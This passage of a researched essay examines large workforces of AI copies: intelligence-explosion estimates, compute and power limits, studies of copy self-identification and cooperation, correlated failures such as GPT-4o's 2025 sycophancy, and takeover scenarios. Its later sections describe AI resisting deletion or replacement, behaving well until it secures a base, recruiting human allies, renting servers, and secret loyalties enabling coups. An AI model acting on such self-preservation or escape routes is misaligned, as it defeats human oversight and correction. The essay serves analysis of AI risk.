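| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 12 months | 9.1 | 6.9 | 5.2 |

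In the last row, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into about 50 months. That can't happen, because every token takes some operations to produce and a chip can do only so many a second. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles like this to bend such a curve into an S shape long before it becomes vertical, but nobody knows where the bend would start.

Several researchers have tried to estimate l and b from the history of software. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concluded that the returns to research could well be high enough for growth to accelerate. In a companion paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of about 1.2 for l ÷ b, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that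 automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. The number of copies a chip can run has been growing at least threefold a year. 80,000 Hours calculates that, at a threefold rate, three years' progress would turn 10 million digital workers into 270 million.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) contains the best-known forecast based on this loop. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He expected that perhaps 100 million automated researchers could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. Davidson and Houlden give that outcome only about a one-in-five chance, even after full automation. The 2027 date may also be too early, since OpenAI's own target for an automated AI researcher is March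 2028.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI research. The central estimates of l ÷ b range from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the fields the 90 per cent interval extends well below 1. Averaged across the fields, l is 1.40 and b is 1.01. At those values, each doubling of efficiency would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, as recent doublings of training efficiency have, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

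The 17-month figure could easily be wrong. By the end of that period, efficiency would be doubling about every two weeks. A large training run can take three months, so most of the later gains would have to come from improving existing models. The figure also relies on a value of 1.40 for l, which means that doubling the researchers more than doubles progress. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents in a swarm is worth three to five times the tokens, which would put l between about 0.5 and 0.7. If l were 0.6 and its ratio to b stayed the same, growth would still accelerate, but the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

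Chan and colleagues point out that the historical data come from a period when compute was also growing fast. Some software improvements help only in large models, so the same research might have achieved less on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise the ratio. These estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the number of copies depends on how efficiently they can run it.

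### Whether more researchers can make up for missing experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better algorithm usually has to train a model to test it, which takes the same kind of chips that run the copies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. If every idea needs a large experiment, adding a million researchers to a laboratory would mostly lengthen the queue of experiments waiting for chips.

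Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution. It is above 1 if extra researchers can largely replace compute, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully, and below 1 if researchers and compute are useful mainly in combination. Suppose that the two matter equally at first, and that a laboratory then gets 1,000 times as many researchers but no more compute for experiments:

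| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | About 330-fold |
| 0.5 | About twofold |
| 0 | None |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that when the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, growth on fixed compute can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible because human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

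They estimated the elasticity from the behavior of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the more a company responds by using compute in place of people, the higher the elasticity. They got 2.58 when they measured compute in the ordinary way, but −0.10 when they counted how many experiments close to the size of the largest models the companies could afford. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

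Neither result deserves much weight. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, although the second estimate is meant to measure how companies adjust that number.

The disagreement depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Developers already make such predictions, with mixed success. Eth and Davidson answer the objection by arguing that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so algorithmic progress could make later experiments faster. This works if useful experiments can stay the same size, but fails if they have to grow with the largest models, because a developer that uses better algorithms to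 train more capable models then also needs more demanding experiments.

The objection applies least to work on running models more efficiently, which is the most direct way to increase the number of copies. Engineers can measure whether new serving software is faster by running it on a few chips, without training anything. But the possible gains are limited. If OpenAI's chips reach between 5 and 30 per cent of their maximum speed when running models, as Epoch AI assumes, perfect serving software could make them at most 3 to 20 times faster. Further gains would have to come from models that need less arithmetic per token, and testing those requires training.

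### What the laboratories measured in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours than the people. Staff still set the priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

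OpenAI published a second report in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so part of the rise may reflect easier or better-chosen work.

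These figures show that copies can take over a growing share of the labour in the loop, but not how much faster OpenAI's models improve as a result, because tasks that nobody gives to an agent may limit how fast a research project moves. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, which is the work that would fit more copies on each chip.

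OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its staff. This suggests that the agents are valuable but that an hour of their work is still worth much less than an hour of a researcher's. If three agent-days were worth three researcher-days, a team should be willing to give up most of its staff.

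Events in August suggest that compute was also scarce. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure machines, and the share of chips running experiments on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting, as the compute objection implies.

Whether skill can replace compute depends partly on how well models choose what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic comparison of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. In April, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

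If better choices made a laboratory's experiments twice as informative, it would gain about as much as it would from doubling the chips it uses for them, and compute would limit research less. But a thousand copies of one model would not necessarily choose experiments any better than a single copy, so this gain would require a better researcher rather than more of them. A win rate of 64 per cent also doesn't measure how much compute the better decisions save, especially in experiments near the size of the largest models, where compute is scarcest.

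Cunningham and colleagues combined several measurements to ask whether the loop could already speed up progress with no growth in staff or chips. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, a 2.7-fold gain in training efficiency raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those points have to increase research effort enough to produce the next 2.7-fold gain, which requires about 15 per cent more effort per point. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, after models had gained 16 points in a little over a year. That is 9 per cent per point, less than the 15 per cent needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very probably too high.

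By this calculation the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and recent points were probably worth more than earlier ones. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work that Anthropic's AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also becoming harder to measure, so outsiders could miss when the loop starts to sustain itself.

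Extra copies would not help with tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software gains that let more copies run from gains that reduce the share of research only people can do. With only the first kind of gain, the human share of the work would limit progress, just as the sequential part of a program limits its speedup under Amdahl's law. To keep progressing, the workforce would need models that become more capable as well as more efficient.

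### Factories and power stations

AI could increase the supply of compute by improving chip technology or by producing more chips (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, 2025). According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, so each doubling of investment came with nearly five doublings of computing power. (The 80,000 Hours article gives this as a fivefold increase, which understates its own figures.) If copies could do the work of chip designers, the returns might be very high, but factories would still have to manufacture each new design.

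The world's stock of AI compute is already growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Copies could speed this up only by shortening the slowest steps, such as building factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced its first advanced chip factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A new memory factory, which would ease the memory shortage, also takes years to build.

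Adding power can take even longer. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted at OpenAI would need about 670 megawatts. By Epoch AI's central estimate, those chips did the work of 7 million people, which comes to a little under 100 watts per person's work. Running ten times as many copies on similar chips would take another 6 gigawatts, the output of about six large nuclear reactors. The first of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in the American state of Georgia took ten years from the start of construction to commercial operation.

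Developers can avoid some of these delays if they pay enough. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, and ran mobile gas turbines on the site while it waited for more power from the grid. But local people can delay a project or stop it altogether. Even if a million copies of an AI could write a planning application in an afternoon, the council would still take months to hear the objections. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled in the previous three years were worth $85 billion.

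Copies also can't pour concrete or install turbines, so they would need human builders or robots. 80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, if converted, could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. It also cites economic modelling by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots that cost less than $10,000 each make the economy grow by 30 per cent a year. Nobody can yet build one at that price. At 30 per cent growth, output would double about every two years and eight months, which would be extraordinary for an economy but much slower than the present growth in the number of AI chips.

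## Whether copies of one model would act together or fail together

A workforce of AI copies, however large, poses a collective threat to people only if most of the copies act alike. A million copies that each serve a different customer are more like a labour market than an army. The sixth premise, that copies may act alike, covers both a common purpose, which could let them carry out a plan, and a common fault, which can do widespread damage that nobody planned.

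### Why copies might act as one

Large groups of people have trouble acting together even when they all want the same result. Sotala takes the explanation from the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose that each of 1,000 workers can spend $10 on a campaign, and that each contribution produces $1,000, which the whole group shares equally. A contributor gets back only $1 for her $10, so a selfish worker leaves the campaign to the others, although everyone would be $990 better off if all contributed. If the workers are copies whose only goal is to raise the group's total, each contributes without supervision, because spending $10 brings the group $1,000. Sotala calls this perfect co-operation and thinks it possible for minds built without self-interest, but adds that uploads might co-operate no better than people do today.

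Identical weights also make copies predictable to one another. Every copy has the same dispositions, so one can estimate what another will do by working out what it would do itself with the same instructions. Owners can predict the copies better too, because, as Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a population of identically motivated agents provides a great deal of data for predicting how any of them will behave.

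The superorganism that Shulman described in 2010 needs members who accept deletion, and he argued that some people already hold views that would let them accept it. In a 2009 survey, philosophers were asked about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer that she dies. An emulated worker who agreed with the first group might think that being replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. Even a worker who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to make them loyal to one another. If she will become two copies and cares equally about both, she best achieves what she wants if each copy cares as much about the other as about itself.

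Shulman expected competition to favor groups whose members accept deletion. These groups get more work out of each computer, so they can pay more for computers, and workers who insist on surviving eventually can't afford the computers they run on. Such groups would also be hard to police. As Bostrom and Shulman note, the law deters people by threatening to punish them personally, which may not deter members willing to sacrifice themselves. A government might have to threaten the group's goals or its creators instead.

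Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee who founded the group behind *AI 2027*. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he argued that if there are only one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of its one to three best models, then "basically 10 minds" get to decide almost everything. That count is right only if all the copies of a model behave like one mind, and identical weights don't guarantee that.

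### Goals that refer to whoever has them

Bostrom and Shulman limit their claim about identical motives to AI systems with "non-indexical goals". An indexical word, such as "I" or "here", refers to different things depending on who uses it. Suppose a car dealer runs two copies of a sales agent. If both have the goal that the dealership sells as many cars as possible, they will pass customers to each other whenever that helps. But they are rivals if both have the goal "that I sell the most cars", even though the goal was copied perfectly.

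Much of what developers train into current assistants is indexical in this way, because each copy is supposed to help whoever is instructing it. When a buyer and a seller use the same model to negotiate, one copy tries to lower the price and the other to raise it. Copies at rival firms work against each other for the same reason. Developers also train in some rules that don't depend on the user, such as refusing to help make biological weapons, and on those points all the copies work toward the same end.

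Copies can also get a common purpose from their instructions. Kokotajlo's count is most plausible when a developer uses a million copies for its own research and gives them all the same long-term project. But if their common purpose comes from the instructions, whoever writes the instructions can direct all the copies, and they would no longer share a purpose if different people took over different groups of them.

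Hanson's more basic objection, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, is that shared values don't guarantee co-ordination. Two coding agents that care only about the payment system can still edit the same file and break each other's changes. Hanson also observes that close agreement on values is common within one body or a small team but much rarer across a species or a nation, which suggests that it gets harder to maintain as groups grow. He thinks copies could get most of the benefits from contracts and property rights, and could even agree to the terms of their lives before they exist. He concedes that copies of one intensively trained worker would co-ordinate a bit better than strangers, but sees no reason to expect this across a whole civilisation.

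Shulman's remedy for drifting values is to replace each copy regularly from the same saved state, but this has a drawback that Hanson also identifies. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge back into one mind, so a group that keeps resetting its members loses much of what they could have learned. AI developers face the same trade-off, because training an agent further on its own work can change its dispositions as well as its skills. The third premise therefore works partly against the sixth, since copies become less alike the more they learn separately. Pooling their learning in one new version would avoid this divergence, but that is hardest when their jobs differ most.

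### Models that learn what "I" refers to

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether models treat a copy as themselves. They trained five downloadable models on 1,200 short questions and answers about what the model is. One version of each model learned that it was its weights, and other versions learned that they were a model family, a goal, a set of preferences or a single running process. The training text expressed no wishes or intentions.

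Hao and Ho then described another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked each version whether that deployment was itself. They also proposed shutting the model down and giving its work either to that deployment or to an unrelated model that could do it equally well. The table shows the share of each answer, averaged across the five models.

| What the model had learned that it is | Calls the double "me" | Accepts replacement by the double | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
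|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no extra training) | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Its running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Without extra training, the models showed no solidarity with their copies, and accepted an unrelated replacement slightly more often than a copy. Identical weights alone evidently don't produce a superorganism. But a small amount of training produced something like the attitude that Shulman's argument requires, in which a copy accepts its own end because another continues. The versions that could exist in several places at once also approved making a needless extra copy of themselves in 42 to 53 per cent of answers, compared with 15 per cent for the models without extra training. A developer could accidentally cause such a change when writing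 a description of its model's character.

The experiment also shows how easily versions of one model can come to disagree. The versions that identified with their weights refused to have them deleted and replaced 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. The family versions defended the rest of their model series 27 points more often, but became more willing to give up everything else. Two versions of the same model could therefore take opposite sides on whether to retire an old one. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, and all of these results come from multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, where no model could act on its choice.

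### Games against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to co-operate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both co-operate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 2.

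The calculation can change if the other player is a copy. Start with both players co-operating, and let b be the probability that if one switches to defecting, the other does too. Defecting then gives an average of

b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b

This is less than 2 whenever b is above one half, so a selfish player who accepts the reasoning will co-operate with a sufficiently similar one. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept it. Under evidential decision theory, a player treats their own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. Under causal decision theory, the player ignores that evidence, because the choice doesn't cause the copy to do anything, and should defect even against an exact duplicate.

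Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play this game after giving them a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar the other player was. They ran each setting ten times. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at a score of 0 to always co-operating at 100, and most of that change had happened by the time the score reached 60 to 80. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 co-operated in 70 per cent of games at a score of 80, but stopped co-operating as the score rose further.

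In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified their choices by their own gain and hardly ever by the common good. Such co-operation is weaker than loyalty because it lasts only while each copy expects the other to choose the same way. It is also easy to exploit. Of the five models that Kundu and colleagues tested on this point, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 trusted a high similarity score even when it supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls. They might also trust an agent that falsely claimed to be a copy.

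Co-operation was much harder to achieve with more than two players, which matters for a workforce of a million. Kundu and colleagues prove a guarantee for n players who are all similar to degree b. If no player can expect to gain by switching, the result falls short of the best common choice by at most this share of the range of possible payoffs:

1 − b^(n − 1)

At 95 per cent similarity, the limit is 5 per cent for two players but more than 99 per cent for a hundred, so the guarantee becomes worthless. Some games need much less similarity than this worst case suggests. Exact duplicates have a b of 1 and lose nothing however many there are, but they would need to run the same model at the same numerical precision, with the same supporting software and instructions. Kundu and colleagues think agents will rarely match this closely in practice.

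In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a 20-round game. Each round, every player received 10 points and could put some into a common pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With two players, each point contributed returned only 0.8 to the giver. They told some models that they were playing against "another AI agent" and others, falsely, that they were playing against themselves. The difference in what models were told changed average contributions by up to 4 points, in either direction. Most models told to favour the common good gave less when told they were playing themselves, while most models told to be selfish gave more. These differences shrank, and some reversed, after Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped asking the models for reasons.

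In the last study, four real copies of one model played together. When told to favour the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew the others were copies. Selfish copies of Llama 4 contributed less, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. Only 7 of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

Long and Teplica warn that their results don't generalise to real-world risks. The players had nothing real at stake and couldn't talk to each other. The models' training data also included a lot about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their choices may reflect that material more than any lasting disposition. The experiments count against the claim that copies collude naturally, since behaviour varied with the model, the wording and the number of players. But they don't test the case that matters most for a takeover, in which many copies with the same instructions work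 on one project for months.

### The same fault everywhere

Copies of a model can do harm in unison without sharing a purpose. If 10,000 investment funds use copies of one model to read the news, and the copies all misread a headline in the same way, the funds may all sell the same shares within seconds. The sales could look coordinated even though the copies never communicated.

In 2021, Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for a large model that developers adapt to many uses. Their report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, calls the growing reliance on a few such models homogenisation. It makes improvements cheap to spread, but everything built on a foundation model can also inherit its defects. (Distillation can pass on some faults too, even when the training text looks harmless.)

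Bommasani and another group followed this up in 2022 by studying how often the same person gets a bad result from every system. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects a fifth of good applicants. If the errors are independent, all ten reject about one good applicant in ten million. If all ten use the same model in the same way, all ten reject the same fifth. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so none would notice the difference. In the group's tests, sharing training data reliably made this kind of failure more common. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

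Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same concern to essential institutions, whose failures may become correlated if they share models or infrastructure. They add that this correlation alone doesn't establish an existential outcome. If a shared model fails, the disruption to a hospital will be temporary if its staff can still work without the model, but the hospital may have to close if it has dismissed them.

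A weakness shared by every copy also helps attackers. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with an exact copy could experiment on it until an attack works, then use that attack against the whole "copy clan". An attacker with a private copy can fail thousands of times without anyone finding out, whereas a fraudster who practises on bank clerks risks arrest at each attempt, and a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next.

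A shared fault of this kind appeared in April 2025, when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to all users of ChatGPT, then about 500 million people a week. The model flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. In one widely reported exchange, it congratulated a user who said he had stopped taking his medication. OpenAI later explained that several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together given too much weight to pleasing people. The company had no test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the new version first had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

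### Correcting every copy at once

OpenAI could also correct every copy quickly. It finished the release on 25 April. Late on 27 April it changed the standing instructions for all the copies, which reduced the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. No employer could change the manner of a human workforce of that size in two days. In medicine, research findings take an average of 17 years to reach routine practice, according to a commonly quoted estimate. Much of that time is spent testing the findings and agreeing on them, so the fair comparison is with the last step, getting surgeons to adopt them. Even then, hospitals have to reach surgeons one at a time, and some will ignore the advice.

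This advantage applies to deliberate misconduct as well as to error. If a developer finds that its model lies to customers in certain circumstances, the developer can retrain the model and replace every copy it runs. It may also be able to test the retrained model on saved contexts from the original incidents, whereas a person who promises to behave better has to be trusted or watched.

But someone has to notice the fault first, and that is harder when every copy makes the same mistake, because there may be no better result to compare it with. A hospital can tell that one surgeon has unusually many complications by comparing her results with her colleagues'. Developers can keep an older version running for comparison, or release a new one to a few users first, but in April 2025 an early trial failed to reveal the problem because the users enjoyed the flattery. A correction can also introduce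 a new fault in every copy, as happened with the flattering version, which was meant as an improvement.

A correction also has to reach the copies. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was ordinary software, but the computers failed together because they shared a flaw, as copies of a model might. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed couldn't receive the repair over the internet, so technicians had to restart them by hand over several days. A developer may have no way to correct copies of a model that have been downloaded or stolen. It can publish a better version, but anyone who has the old one can keep running it.

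## How a large workforce of copies could lead to catastrophe

A glut of skilled workers would lower wages and put people out of work. Writers differ on what further steps could lead from there to a catastrophe. Some of their arguments depend on the AI being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Some depend on it being superhuman, meaning better than the best people at nearly all mental work, and at least one depends on neither condition.

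### Defeat by numbers

Karnofsky wrote his essay on Cold Takes partly for readers who found the idea of a war between AI and humanity comical. He thinks the danger doesn't depend on a superintelligence that could invent overpowering weapons and out-plan everyone, which earlier accounts mostly relied on. He supposes that AI systems have roughly human abilities and that, for some reason, they work together to defeat humanity, meaning that they kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He leaves the reasons they might do this for later essays.

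Karnofsky's several hundred million copies would outnumber American military personnel, including reserves, by more than 100 to one. People of working age would still outnumber 300 million copies by about 17 to one, so "defeat by numbers" is a misleading name for the first stage. Karnofsky treats several hundred million as a starting point, and expects the copies to earn money and do research until there are billions of them. But even before then, they could outnumber the people working in important fields. About 5.5 million people work in computer security, so 300 million copies could outnumber them by 55 to one.

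Karnofsky also suggests that the copies' "virtual economy" could become at least as big as the human one. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so to match that, 300 million copies would each have to earn $400,000 a year. Some software engineers earn that much, but their pay would fall if 300 million copies offered to do the same work. So the copies would have to create new products and industries, which takes longer than filling existing jobs.

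Karnofsky imagines a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming even though the attackers had no bodies on Earth. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that software can't hurt anyone. But it assumes that the attackers are hostile and united, which are the most doubtful parts of the argument, since experiments so far show no general tendency for copies to side with one another. The argument depends on AI being misaligned but not on it being superhuman, and it includes no estimate of how likely misalignment is.

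### Fifty million geniuses

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when a new country appears in about 2027. It has 50 million inhabitants, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and they think much faster than people do. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If each inhabitant did only ten times as much thinking per day as a person, together they would do as much as 500 million people.

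He believes that the adviser should worry about five things:

1. The country might have hostile aims, and might be able to dominate the world through weapons, hacking, influence or manufacturing.
2. If its inhabitants follow instructions, terrorists could use some of them to cause destruction on a much larger scale.
3. A dictator or a company might control the whole country and use it to seize power.
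4. Even if it only traded peacefully, it could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
5. The new technology it produced could change the world too quickly for societies to remain stable.

All five assume superhuman AI, because Amodei defines the inhabitants that way. Only the first requires the AI to be misaligned. The second and third work best if the AI does exactly what it is told, and the last two could happen whether or not the AI is misaligned.

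Amodei worries that some of the strange, unplanned behaviours models already develop could prove persistent and destructive. For example, a model might conclude that it is in a video game whose object is to eliminate the other players. He doesn't think misalignment is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds. He criticises the argument that training must produce AI with a single goal and a drive for power, because Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from their training text.

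Fifty million is a reasonable forecast of the number of copies, since it falls within Li and Bye's range for how many frontier agents could run on chips made by the end of 2027. How capable the copies would be is less certain. Models already prove unsolved theorems, as Amodei's definition requires, but none that Epoch AI tested in November 2026 did ordinary office work to the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The word "country" also suggests a common government, which copies working for different customers wouldn't have.

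The number of copies matters less for the second risk than it seems to. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* treats a large AI workforce as something that makes other dangers worse, because automated research could produce new weapons before anyone has a defence. But it adds that an AI skilled only in biotechnology could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Someone malicious might need only one copy for that, so limiting the number of copies would give little protection.

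### Copying as one advantage of a superhuman mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Their main argument is about the quality of AI's thinking. They argue that present training methods can't reliably give AI the goals its developers want, and that a superhuman mind with other goals would take the resources people need to live, much as people destroy orangutans' forests without ill will towards orangutans. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction at over 90 per cent if governments don't act soon.

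This argument requires AI that is both misaligned and superhuman, but it could hold even with very few copies. Copying matters more to a second claim in the book. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think that even AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity, because it could almost instantly make many copies of itself that share the same goal, think faster than people and never rest. This is close to Karnofsky's argument but puts more emphasis on speed. Both arguments require AI to be misaligned, but not superhumanly intelligent.

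The book's online supplement explains how large the advantage in speed might be. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that a transistor can switch a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about 100 times. They then suppose, generously to the brain, that it takes 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one firing:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000

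A digital mind could therefore think 10,000 times as fast as a person. They present this as what physics allows, and the figure is much too high for language models. The fast copies in Dean's example would write 1,350 tokens a second, about 160 times the speed at which people think in words. A copy also often needs more tokens than a person for the same task.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with AI to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that people can expect to win even though they can't predict its moves. However, chess gives both players the same pieces. A grandmaster can usually beat Stockfish in a slow game if it starts without its queen, and an AI workforce would also start any conflict at a disadvantage, without land, legal rights or hands. The supplement gives the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who used fairly small advantages to dominate other groups. Fewer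 than a thousand Spaniards besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, but they had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had already killed many of the defenders. The example supports the idea that a small force can win if it can recruit allies.

### Soldiers and officials who won't refuse

The fourth argument is that people could use AI to take power. Anyone who attempts a coup needs other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The soldiers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that this protection disappears once AI can do the work of soldiers and officials.

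"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways that one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally. The head of an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army and the ministries later adopt. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

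A simple calculation shows why copies are so useful to a plotter. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each of whom would obey with a probability of 95 per cent. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 obey is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent

If copies of one model do all 100 jobs, and they all respond to the order in the same way, the chance that they all obey is 95 per cent. The plotters can also test the model in private first, which they can't safely do with officers. Real officers influence one another, so the difference is smaller in practice, but copies are still more likely than officers to all obey.

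The same uniformity could stop a coup. If a developer trains the model to refuse illegal orders, and the training works, every copy will refuse them. The outcome then depends on who can change the model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers and governments to agree on rules against using AI for coups, search models for hidden loyalties, and prevent anyone from directing the copies alone.

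This argument doesn't depend on AI being misaligned or superhuman. The copies only have to be about as good as the people they replace, though more capable copies would make the third route easier. Copies could replace officials sooner than soldiers, because a tax inspector or a censor can work entirely on a computer, while an army also needs drones or robots. Even so, a plotter might need far fewer human soldiers than before.

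A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that this danger and misalignment are linked. Someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and can't easily use other people to control it. The attempt could therefore make it very easy for a misaligned system to keep the power for itself.

### Switching off the servers

The most obvious reply to these arguments is that people can turn off the machines. At the rate estimated earlier for OpenAI's chips, a workforce of 100 million copies would need nearly 10 gigawatts of power. Data centres on that scale and the power lines that supply them are easy to find.

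Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for hostile AI. He replies that the copies would behave well until they had a base that people couldn't shut down, much as rebels avoid hopeless attacks on a government. They could recruit human allies with money, threats or promises, and have them rent servers and buy property. They could break into a company's systems while appearing to work for the company as usual. They might also strike a deal with a government. Once a base had enough weapons and allies, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states today.

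Such a base would be expensive now. Epoch AI's central estimate is that a million human-equivalent workers need about 69,000 H100s, which would cost between $1.5 billion and $2.4 billion a year at the rental prices Air and colleagues give. A front company could hardly spend that much without attracting attention. But if the compute needed for a fixed piece of work falls fourfold a year, after two years the same workforce would cost roughly $94 million to $150 million a year. Cloud providers' identity checks are an obstacle for agents, but a human ally with a genuine passport could pass them.

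Limiting the number of copies wouldn't remove this danger, according to Karnofsky. If the world had plenty of chips but allowed very little AI to run on them, a single escaped system would have hardly any competition for server space. He uses Shulman's phrase for this situation, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A limit on copies would have to come with tight security for the weights and close monitoring of the chips.

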